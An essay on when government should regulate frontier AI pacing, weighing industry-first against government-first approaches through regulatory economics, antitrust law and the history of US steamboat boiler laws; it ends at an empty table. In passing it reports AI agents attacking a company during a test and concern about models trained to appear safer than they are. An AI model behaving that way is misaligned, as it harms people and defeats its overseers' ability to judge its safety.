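# When to bring government into industry AI safety proposals, and how timing affects the quality of regulation

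## What the argument about timing claims

Some people in the field of artificial intelligence (AI) think developers should work out a concrete safety scheme before government gets involved, because officials who act without one may write weak or clumsy rules. Others want government involved from the start. The debate over when to regulate mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies make.

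The argument about timing sharpened on 28 July 2026, when employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting AI. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance, not necessarily stopping them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

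An early copy of the statement carried 1,171 names, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a rough count by company, in which the signatories made up about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% at Anthropic.

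John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. He would also welcome it if the companies voluntarily began work on coordination mechanisms, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". He wrote nothing more on the point. He did not claim that early government involvement leads to bad rules, and the statement he signed asks for government support. A news report by The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, described his comment as a preference for voluntary design before the government steps in, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote. Schulman's "also" and "even" suggest that he wanted both government involvement and voluntary work by the companies, and that he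 wanted the companies to get started.

Leicht (2026) stated the worry about bad rules more plainly in a later essay, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, on 18 November 2026. He predicted that American politicians will eventually try to pace AI, once the speed of progress frightens them, and will ask for a clever way to do it. If nobody has one, he expects them to "go for the blunt way to pace instead" by shutting down a lab or two, banning the release of new models, or calling in the chief executives and telling them that AI may no longer be used to improve AI. Leicht offers no historical cases for this forecast, but it had some support by the time he wrote. Nolan had described the White House restricting frontier models over the preceding two months with few rules and little transparency.

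Leicht's remedy is to prepare mechanisms now and, eventually, the text of a bill. He does not assign that work to the companies. He assumes that government will not wait, so his warning is not an argument that it should.

### Three separate claims

The full argument, that developers should settle a scheme before government becomes involved, depends on three claims: a concrete proposal should exist before anyone makes rules, industry should write it, and government should stay out until industry has done so. Rules need technical detail, and engineers at the companies have it, but these facts don't by themselves show that government should wait for the engineers to finish. Each claim needs its own evidence about who has the knowledge and what would make them use it.

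A concrete proposal here means one that specifies what someone must measure, which results trigger which actions, who checks, and what follows a failure. The July statement specifies none of these. Mowshowitz thought a letter of that kind would have made a serious mistake by trying to include the form of an intervention. He may be right, but someone still has to work out those details. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the statement, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for how to do it.

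Leicht sorts the possible methods into input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power; safety gates, which hold back further development until a system meets a standard; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. To turn an input limit, for example, into a concrete proposal, someone has to decide how to count the computing power used for research, what level triggers a restriction, who inspects the data centres, and what penalty a company faces for cheating.

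People outside the companies can do this work, so someone can want concrete proposals without wanting industry to write them. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* about a week after the statement. The companies have since offered ideas too, including Amodei's principles for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But in December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* described countless proposals for slowing AI and no exact idea of what pacing would look like. The argument about timing depends on having a scheme that people accept as workable, and publishing a proposal evidently does not guarantee that.

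A person can want companies to do much of the drafting and still want government present throughout. OpenAI's endorsement comes close to this view. The company wanted to join its rivals and open-source developers in work "led by the U.S. government". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, agreed with the company that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, rather than individual labs.

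A person can also make the claim about order without proposing a safety scheme. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes advocates of laissez-faire who credit the policies that shielded the internet from regulation in the 1990s with creating the modern digital economy. Someone who reasons this way about AI wants government to stay out, even if nobody has a safety scheme.

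Some people reject the claim about order outright. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, accept that the case for pacing is uncertain but still want the US to take "low-regret" actions now, meaning measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. Fist's suggestions, as Mowshowitz relays them, include better monitoring, more transparency and more technical capacity inside government. None of these requires a finished scheme, and they may help someone produce one, because officials who can see what is happening inside the companies can better judge a draft. Government involvement can mean anything from collecting information to passing a statute, so an argument against an early statute may not apply to early monitoring.

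Companies can also do only so much about pacing on their own. They can draft a mechanism, but rivals who agree to slow down together may violate competition law; Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust when he signed. Each company would also want proof that the others had really slowed, which experts consulted by Nolan gave as the reason the labs wanted government-backed verification. An industry pacing scheme that never involved government would probably not work, however well drafted.

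Industry-first means that companies or their engineers write a working scheme before government makes rules. Government-first means that government passes laws or issues orders before any working technical scheme exists. Many histories will fit neither term neatly, such as those in which officials and engineers wrote the scheme together.

### What counts as a poorly designed rule

To test whether early government involvement produces bad rules, we need a way to recognise a bad rule other than disliking it. Carvão and colleagues define regulatory failure as intervention that misses its stated objectives or does net social harm. This definition is sensible, but it can take decades to tell whether a rule has failed, and opposing sides will weigh the harms differently. Four narrower faults are easier to check. A rule is poorly designed if it aims at the wrong thing, if nobody can measure compliance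 or enforce it, if it costs a lot but adds little safety, or if officials cannot revise it.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act addressed AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out after the proposal, and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), negotiators were still struggling with this gap in the last weeks of their talks. An industry draft from 2021 might well have had the same gap, so it may not be the fault of officials for starting too early.

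Compliance with a rule that sounds simple can be hard to measure. Leicht considers input limits attractive because computing power is easy to measure, but objects that companies could game them fairly easily. Compliance with a ban on AI that improves AI would be even harder to measure. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing most of the code merged into its codebase. An inspector would need to distinguish ordinary programming help from the banned activity.

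A rule's drawbacks have to be weighed against what it achieves. Carvão and colleagues list ways in which rules can do more harm than good. Rules can impose compliance burdens, protect established firms, and lead companies to move abroad or design around them, which leaves the risk in place. The same measure can also be reasonable for one purpose and nearly useless for another. If a government bans new releases to slow the growth of AI capabilities, companies lose revenue at once, but their researchers can go on building stronger models internally. ChinaTalk makes the same distinction about delayed releases, which give time for safety tests but do not slow the growth of capabilities.

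Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates can write early assumptions into law, where they are hard to revise. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) similarly requires that officials be able to adjust slowdown mechanisms as evidence comes in. The ability to revise matters most where the least is known. A mistaken threshold does much less damage if an agency can change it next month than if the change needs another act of Congress.

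Industry schemes can have all four faults as well, so the test has to apply to both sides. Another risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees instead of the public. Carvão and colleagues draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that firms with much at stake have stronger incentives to shape rules than scattered consumers do. Capture can happen without corruption, because if only the companies understand the technology, officials may adopt their view of it. The resulting rule can be measurable, cheap and revisable but still address the wrong problem.

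The argument so far leaves out the harm that occurs while there is no rule. An excellent rule adopted after an accident has to be compared with a mediocre one that might have prevented it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, society can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

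A young technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only when people use it at scale. By then businesses and users rely on it, and they resist interference. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the problem as a tension between two requirements, knowing the risk and being able to control it.

The dilemma supports both waiting until someone knows enough to write a concrete proposal and acting before the companies become too entrenched to regulate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a strong version of the case for acting early, using an analogy to epidemics. Closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least, and may no longer work by the time they know more. The analogy holds to the extent that AI risks spread in the same cascading way, which is uncertain.

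Companies test their models before anyone else sees them, so they may learn of a danger earlier than officials do. But they are also the interests that make later control difficult, and waiting for them gives them time to become stronger. Waiting for more knowledge also does not help much if the people who interpret it have reasons to be optimistic. The UCLA article gives the example of fisheries, where political pressure pushes people to resolve uncertainty in favour of larger catches.

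In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described the dilemma as it applies to AI. He wrote that premature regulation could be ill-conceived, but that slowness could mean tolerating high risk, and research could take decades to mature. He proposed that companies publish rough commitments to take certain precautions if their models show certain dangerous capabilities, then revise them quickly, much as they revise their products. This is probably the most sympathetic case for letting companies draft first. Yet Karnofsky thought that premature pressure to follow voluntary standards could also be ill-conceived, so having companies write the standards does not make up for the lack of knowledge. He also saw a role for policymakers from the start, in encouraging companies to develop and keep revising their practices.

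Collingridge still saw ways to control technology. Genus and Stirling explain that he recommended making decisions that people can correct, keeping a range of technical options open, and choosing designs that tolerate error. The UCLA article adds evidence that the dilemma is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions afterwards. Acting this late works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Control has also worked better when the causes of harm were already familiar than when they were new, and when a few competent organisations ran the dangerous facilities, as with nuclear power. It has worked less well for broad, loosely defined capabilities. Knowledge of frontier AI's harms looks poor, but control looks somewhat easier because so few companies build it.

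### Questions for past cases

The dilemma cannot show how often early government involvement leads to bad rules. That is a historical question, and comparing earlier technologies on the same set of questions offers some evidence.

One question is who wrote the first workable proposal. It may have been a company, but it may equally have been an academic, an engineering society or a government laboratory. Another question is how concrete the proposal was when government acted. The four parts of a concrete proposal matter here because a list of good intentions and a tested standard would give officials very different material to work with.

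An industry-first case may be poor evidence for keeping government out if there was a background threat, meaning a believable prospect that government would impose rules unless industry acted. The companies may have acted only because they feared a law. Their motive may also have been forestalling, which means adopting voluntary measures to make a law less likely to pass. It can be hard to tell a good scheme from a successful attempt to avoid regulation for several years.

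The four faults are criteria for judging the resulting rule itself, while accidents, compliance and cost show how it worked in practice. Where government waited, the injuries and losses during the wait are also part of the result.

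## Reasons for and against letting industry go first

The usual case for letting AI companies draft the rules starts with what their staff know. They train the models, see failures that outsiders never hear about, and can tell which tests take an afternoon and which would delay a release by months. An official without this information may demand a test that nobody can run, or insist on one safeguard when a cheaper one would work as well. Segerson and Miceli (1997) argue similarly in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a voluntary agreement can cost less than a law because it gives the polluter more freedom in how to meet the target.

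The people who know the most also have the most to lose from a strict rule. The AI Futures Project would like companies to disclose how they divide up their computing power, what safety incidents they have had, and whether they have trained their models to appear safer than they are. It doubts that companies will do this unilaterally, because it is not in their competitive interest. Many companies have begun to share such information with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But a regulator that works from a company's draft will mostly learn what the company chose to include. Government can get much of the same knowledge without having companies write the rules, by requiring disclosure or placing auditors inside the companies.

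Outside auditors only partly remove the conflict of interest. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press independent risk assessors to accept that their AIs aren't risky, and it thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A weak system of assessment could also crowd out rules that are harder to game. This danger is presumably greater when the companies design the assessment themselves.

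### Agreed measurements

A mandate also needs measurements that both sides accept, and many of these don't exist yet for frontier AI. Suppose a law required companies to use a quarter of their computing power for safety research. An inspector would have to tell safety research apart from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, because the companies know more than the regulator does and because most research is probably a mixture of the two.

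To get around the problem, the group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done with that share of their computing power. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

The proposal is untested, and the group concedes that too much openness could make the safety research less useful, since companies would keep their best methods out of it. The group would therefore start with a low minimum, around 5% of computing power, and raise it once companies and auditors had worked out the exceptions. This supports holding a trial before imposing a strict mandate, but gives less support to leaving the measurement to industry alone. The group credits Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, with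 inspiring the idea, but people outside the companies worked out this version, and government could help run the trial. Officials could also set up checks on how companies use their computing power before enforcing any limit on it.

### Rules that can change

A company can revise its safety policy in weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Lawmakers who act early may also write a mistaken assumption into law, as the European Commission nearly did when its draft AI Act left out general-purpose models. Anthropic raised a similar concern in its 2024 letters on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

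But a company can weaken a voluntary rule as quickly as it can improve one, and it will be most tempted to weaken it when a rival pulls ahead. Legislators can also keep a law flexible by letting an agency adjust its thresholds. The AI Futures Project proposes something like this, with government measuring the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and changing the limits on computing power as results come in.

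Rules that officials can easily change are also easier to abuse. A fixed limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company. If the rule depends on an assessor's judgement of risk, a government can use it to punish a company it dislikes, and the bias would be hard to prove. The AI Futures Project counts this against its own preferred scheme. Someone who distrusts the current government may therefore reasonably prefer a cruder rule, even if it becomes outdated sooner.

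Another weakness of voluntary rules is that they bind only the companies that sign. A company that stays out avoids the cost and still benefits if the others' efforts prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. However, Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part.

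The result may not carry over well to AI. If half an industry cuts its pollution, the air gets cleaner even if the other half does nothing, but if three AI companies slow down and a fourth does not, the fourth may set the pace for everyone.

### What happens if everyone waits

If government waits for industry to draft safety proposals, companies may put off drafting them because no law requires it, and the first rule may then follow an accident. Anthropic made this argument in its October 2024 essay *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to hasty, badly designed rules that held back progress without preventing the risks. Anthropic already had a draft to offer, since it wanted the law to make developers publish safety policies like the one it had written for itself.

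The AI Futures Project goes further, arguing that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier AI with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make pacing more effective and less costly. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which the government would order companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Companies would keep earning revenue, and compliance would be fairly simple to check. However, companies could still prepare training data for later use and make existing models cheaper to run.

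The group's more refined options need more work. One would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Another would let companies use an AI model in AI research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. The most ambitious would cap the risk itself, for example at a 1% chance per month that a company causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk for each company, and the company would comply if a weighted average of their estimates stayed under the cap. The group admits that this would take longer to prepare and be difficult to do well. METR's existing report on frontier risks, for example, lacks the numerical estimates that the cap would need.

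The claim that government could act today therefore holds mainly for a pause, which is close to the blunt measure that Leicht fears. The group spent less than a week on these proposals and notes that some may need approval from Congress, so agencies may lack the power to impose even a technically simple rule.

Still, the proposals weaken the case for keeping government out until a good scheme is ready. Officials already have a crude option and can help prepare a better one. The group wants government and companies to test the schemes together now. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they agree on a moderate trial because institutions learn how to do this partly through practice. They also worry about waiting for AI to reach a particular level of capability. By the time people agree that it has, AI may have passed a more dangerous level, or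 the government may have changed its mind.

### The antitrust limit

Some schemes need government early because of US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight examined what this might mean for AI companies that agree to slow down together.

Some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without examining their actual effects on the market. Courts judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A promise by rival AI companies to develop capabilities more slowly could count as a restriction of output. If a court saw it as only that, Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

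The rule of reason may not help much either, because making a technology safer does not obviously benefit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous work. An AI company would be making a rather similar argument if it defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

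The legal risk of an agreement depends heavily on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would treat the two very differently. Existing law partly protects joint research, so companies can do a good deal of drafting by themselves, and any of them can invite outside evaluators without asking its rivals. They run a much larger risk if they agree to cap the computing power used in a training run, or to all stop at a certain level of capability.

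Amodei accepted this when he called for pacing in September 2026, writing that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. This is a fair answer for anything OpenAI does alone, because Section 1 concerns agreements, and a company that decides on its own to slow down hasn't made one. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July.

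The answer doesn't cover the case that worries most advocates of pacing, in which each company would slow down only if the others did too. The companies would then need an agreement to slow down, which would probably require government involvement.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Economists have studied the related question of why a company would agree to a costly rule that no law imposes. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave an influential answer for pollution. In their model, a regulator and a company try to agree on how much the company will cut its pollution, and if they fail, the legislature may pass a law. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, note that Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of that law as fixed, so neither the regulator nor the company can change it.

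Each side compares the agreement, which requires effort *q*, with what it expects if the talks fail. In that case, a law requiring effort *L* passes with probability *p*. The company accepts if the cost of *q* is no more than *p* times the cost of *L*. The regulator accepts if the value of *q* is at least *p* times the value of *L*. An agreement is possible when some level of effort satisfies both conditions.

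In an example with invented numbers, a law would require an effort of 10 and has a 0.3 probability of passing if talks fail. The cost of effort to the company is the effort squared, so the law would cost it 100, and refusing to agree costs it 30 on average. It will therefore accept any effort up to about 5.5, the square root of 30. A regulator that cares only about effort expects an average of 3 (0.3 times 10) if talks fail, so it will accept nothing lower. Any agreement between 3 and 5.5 suits both sides.

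| Probability of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The gap exists because cost rises faster than effort. A guaranteed effort of 3 costs the company 9, while a 30% chance of having to make an effort of 10 costs it 30 on average. Both limits fall to zero as the threat vanishes. Segerson and Miceli likewise found, in the 1997 version of their work, that a more likely law generally leads to a stronger agreement, and that a sufficiently likely one can, but doesn't always, lead to the best possible level of effort.

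The regulator's limit depends on what it values. Suppose it also counts the company's costs, so that an effort of *q* is worth 20*q* minus *q* squared, which is highest at 10. It would then accept an effort of only 1.6. A regulator that has come to share the industry's views might settle for something near this lower figure.

The same example can also account for industry's better knowledge. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook on environmental economics, assumes that each unit of effort costs less under an agreement because the company chooses the method. If the agreement halved the cost of every level of effort in the example, the company would accept up to 7.7 units of effort instead of 5.5. This is the most attractive argument for letting industry do the drafting, since the public gets more safety for the same threat.

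The model therefore supports letting companies draft before a law passes, but only if there is some prospect of one. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that if government legislated first and negotiated afterwards, the company would have no reason to enter the agreement. Legislation therefore has to remain a threat throughout the talks. If government promised to stay away until industry had finished, *p* would be zero for that period and the company would accept nothing costly.

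Fleckinger and Glachant define zero effort as doing everything that pays for itself and nothing more. An AI company making zero effort in this sense might still take many precautions to please customers, keep its staff or avoid an expensive failure. The threat of regulation matters for precautions beyond these. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, similarly cites scholars who think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat.

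Fleckinger and Glachant extend the model to let the company influence the probability of a law, as real companies can. Their company first cuts some pollution on its own. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less work into getting one through the legislature, so *p* falls. In the example above, suppose the company begins with a voluntary effort of 2 and the probability of a law drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Refusing an agreement now costs the company 23.2 on average (a 20% chance of paying 100 and an 80% chance of paying 4). The most effort it will agree to falls from 5.5 to 4.8, so its early effort leads to a weaker agreement. In this example, the limit falls only if the probability drops below about 0.27.

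Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that unilateral action by industry makes society worse off when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, but better off when the regulator can only use a law. They also find that early action makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chances of passing. An early voluntary scheme for AI could therefore be good or bad for the public, depending on what government intends to do next.

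The company also has to keep its word, and voluntary agreements are rarely legally binding. Glachant (2004) explains in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that if a company breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature. The punishment therefore comes later, and a company that cares mostly about the present may sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law.

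In the example, refusing an agreement costs the company 30. If the company counts later costs at half their size, the threat is worth only 15 and it will keep a promise of no more than 3.9. If it counts them at less than 30%, it won't keep any promise the regulator would have accepted. Companies in a race plausibly discount the future heavily, because a few months' lead may be worth a great deal.

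Companies also weaken laws by lobbying legislatures, so Glachant doesn't conclude that laws are always better. In his model, a voluntary agreement never achieves the best outcome, but it can do better than the law that would otherwise have passed. This happens when the legislature resists lobbying and the company cares about the future, or when the legislature yields to lobbying and the company doesn't care about the future. A fair comparison therefore considers the law that is likely to pass and how far companies are likely to comply with a voluntary scheme.

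### When companies forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studies companies that act voluntarily to stop a law from coming up at all. In its model, which the 1998 working paper by Maxwell and colleagues sets out in detail, companies first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and lobby for deeper cuts. If they do, the companies lobby against them, and the strength of the rule depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies compete in the market as usual.

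Organising takes consumers time and money, which gives companies a chance to head off a law by voluntarily providing less than it would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost the public 40. The campaign is then worth 60 after costs, so the public is better off not campaigning if the companies voluntarily provide slightly more than that. If a campaign would cost 95, the companies need to provide only a little more than 5, and if it would cost more than 100, they need to provide nothing. If it would cost only 5, they would have to provide more than 95, and they may prefer to risk the law.

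Maxwell and colleagues found that everyone can be better off when voluntary measures forestall a law. In the example, the public gets 60 without having to campaign, and the companies avoid a stricter rule. They conclude that antitrust policy should let industries coordinate on voluntary measures, because companies can forestall a law in more situations when they act together. They also doubt that government should pay for consumers to take part in politics. If lobbying became too easy, companies might give up on voluntary measures, and both sides could end up worse off. Their data on releases of toxic chemicals fit the prediction that companies cut pollution more when the threat of regulation grows.

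These conclusions rest on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. The voluntary commitment has to be binding, for instance because the company has built it into its production process. Each side's lobbying must have little effect on how well the other side's extra lobbying works. Consumers also have to be able to judge what they are getting. If an AI company offers a safety scheme worth 20 and the public believes it is worth 60, the company forestalls the law and the public loses. Since companies know far more than anyone else about their own models, this seems to me the most serious problem with applying these conclusions to AI. Even where the conditions hold, Maxwell and colleagues find that the political contest produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation can be even further from the best level.

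Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary schemes reduce the demand for laws in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Each group read about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined.

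*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a later replication that found no such effect in its full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, the effect was less than two points out of 100. The researchers think companies' voluntary efforts are unlikely to matter much for public support. This is somewhat reassuring about voters, but it doesn't show how those efforts affect officials, who decide whether to spend their time on a bill. The result also suggests that an industry gets little political benefit from a scheme that its largest members refuse to join.

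### A break-even calculation

The example below uses invented numbers to show what determines how likely a better law must be for waiting to make sense. The arithmetic does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Suppose an early law yields 5 units of safety a year for 10 years, or 50 in total. A better law would yield 9 units a year but start 2 years later, for a total of 72 over the remaining 8 years. The better law passes with probability *s*, and if it fails there is no law. Waiting therefore yields 72*s* units on average, which is more than 50 only if *s* is above about 0.69.

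This calculation treats the early law as fixed, which understates its value. Suppose the law has an even chance of being raised to 9 units a year after 2 years. It then yields 10 units in the first two years and an average of 7 a year in the remaining 8, for a total of 66. Waiting is then better only if *s* exceeds 0.92. An early law is therefore worth a good deal more if officials can revise it, and the argument for waiting depends heavily on the law being hard to change.

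Other assumptions favour waiting:

| Change to the original example | Waiting wins if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|
| The early law yields only 2 units a year | 0.28 |
| If the better law fails, the early law starts after 2 years instead | 0.31 |
| Voluntary measures yield 3 units a year whenever there is no law | 0.42 |
| The first 2 years carry no risk, so a law then adds nothing | 0.56 |

People who expect the first law to be nearly useless, or who think it will still be available later, can therefore defend waiting even if they aren't confident that a better law will pass. The voluntary measures in the table also help the case for waiting by making the wait less dangerous. But if these measures make the better law less likely to pass, they also reduce *s*. If they reduced it from 0.6 to 0.4, waiting would no longer be worth it.

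Counting safety in yearly units also leaves out irreversible harm. If a catastrophe in the second year meant that the eight better years never came, a mediocre law that prevented it would have been worth far more than 5 units a year. The calculation works best for harms that a society can recover from and learn from.

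## Steam boilers in the United States, 1830 to 1915

A society can learn from accidents like steamboat boiler explosions, which were frequent but never threatened the whole country. The explosions led to the first federal safety regulation in the United States, in 1838. Congress passed a much stronger act in 1852.

"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), by the historian John G. Burke, describes a failed unregulated system that gave way to increasingly enlightened laws. "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux" (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) disputes this, with figures showing that steamboats on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and the Ohio, were becoming safer well before Congress acted.

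An episode in 1824 supports the worry about regulating in ignorance. After a high-pressure boiler on the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had little time left in the session and almost no information about boilers, and the resolution did not pass. This was probably fortunate, because a ban would have removed the engines that suited the western rivers best. Langlois and colleagues also note that before 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones. Those figures are not adjusted for how many boilers of each type were in use, but they give little support for a ban.

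### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836. His team blew up test boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

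The team proved that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen. Many people had believed that it did, and that the hydrogen exploded. The team found that the more water it injected into very hot steam, the more the pressure fell, which contradicted another theory that cold water entering a boiler full of such steam flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so a crew that watched only for a surge might get no warning.

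Watching for low water was more useful. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. The crew usually kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Burke, quoted in the online discussion *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, adds that the team found that the usual taps for checking the water level were misleading. A glass tube was much more reliable if the crew kept it free of sediment. The team also made suggestions about the quality of iron and fusible alloys, which melt when a boiler overheats and let the steam escape.

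The Franklin Institute published the first part of its report in 1836 and included a draft law with its findings. The Institute, a society of scientists and mechanics independent of both the steamboat owners and the government, did the work at the request of the House and partly at public expense. The government was therefore involved before the proposal was written and helped to produce it, although the first statute came later.

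### The weak act of 1838

In 1832, while the experiments were still under way, the House considered a bill to fund federal inspections and ban building up steam in a stopped boat without enough water in its boilers, but the bill failed. Opponents of regulation, who tended to be Democrats, appealed to property rights. They also argued, as the Senate Committee on Commerce later reported, that owners would hardly neglect anything that made their boats safer.

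The Senate passed a new bill early in 1838, and the House passed it after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, while White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, counts 81. White's account shows why an owner's self-interest may not be enough to prevent explosions. The *Moselle* was famous as the fastest boat on the water, and its captain wanted to protect that reputation after a rival came close to matching its speed.

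In July the U.S. Congress passed an act "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers. When an owner applied, a federal judge appointed someone to inspect the boat. Inspectors had to examine the boilers every six months and certify whether they considered them "sound and fit for use". The act did not tell inspectors how to decide, and it set no maximum pressure and required no test. Owners paid $5 for each inspection, which according to Langlois and colleagues was the inspectors' only income. Inspections were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler by looking at it.

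The act also required owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but appointed no one to examine them. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. When a boat stopped, the crew had to open the safety valve or face a $200 penalty. This relieved the pressure but did not replace the water boiling away, a problem the failed bill of 1832 had tried to address.

Congress relied more on punishment after an accident. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

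Of the four parts of a concrete proposal, the act specified who would check and what the penalties would be, but not what to measure or what result should keep a boat in port. Congress already had the Institute's findings, so a lack of technical work does not explain these omissions.

Langlois and colleagues think the study influenced the act, but the study's sponsors printed only 500 copies apart from the version in the Institute's journal. Few people on the rivers knew of it, and arguments about why boilers exploded continued for another decade. So a concrete proposal existed in 1838, but the people who would have to comply with it had not accepted it as workable.

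### What Congress changed in 1852

By March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce had reported that the act fell far short of what was needed and that about 200 people had died in the past year. In 1844 a member of the House introduced *A Bill To amend an act*, which would have set qualifications for engineers. In 1848 a House committee reported *A Bill Supplementary to an act*, which would have required disinterested witnesses at inspections. The Commissioner of Patents also carried out another study of the causes of explosions. His report, printed in 10,000 copies in 1849, included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, which was by then more than ten years old.

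Seven explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number must include other waters or be too high.

Congress passed the second act in August 1852. According to White, newspapers and engineers had suggested fixes to the first act, and the English system of steamboat regulation served as a model.

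| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
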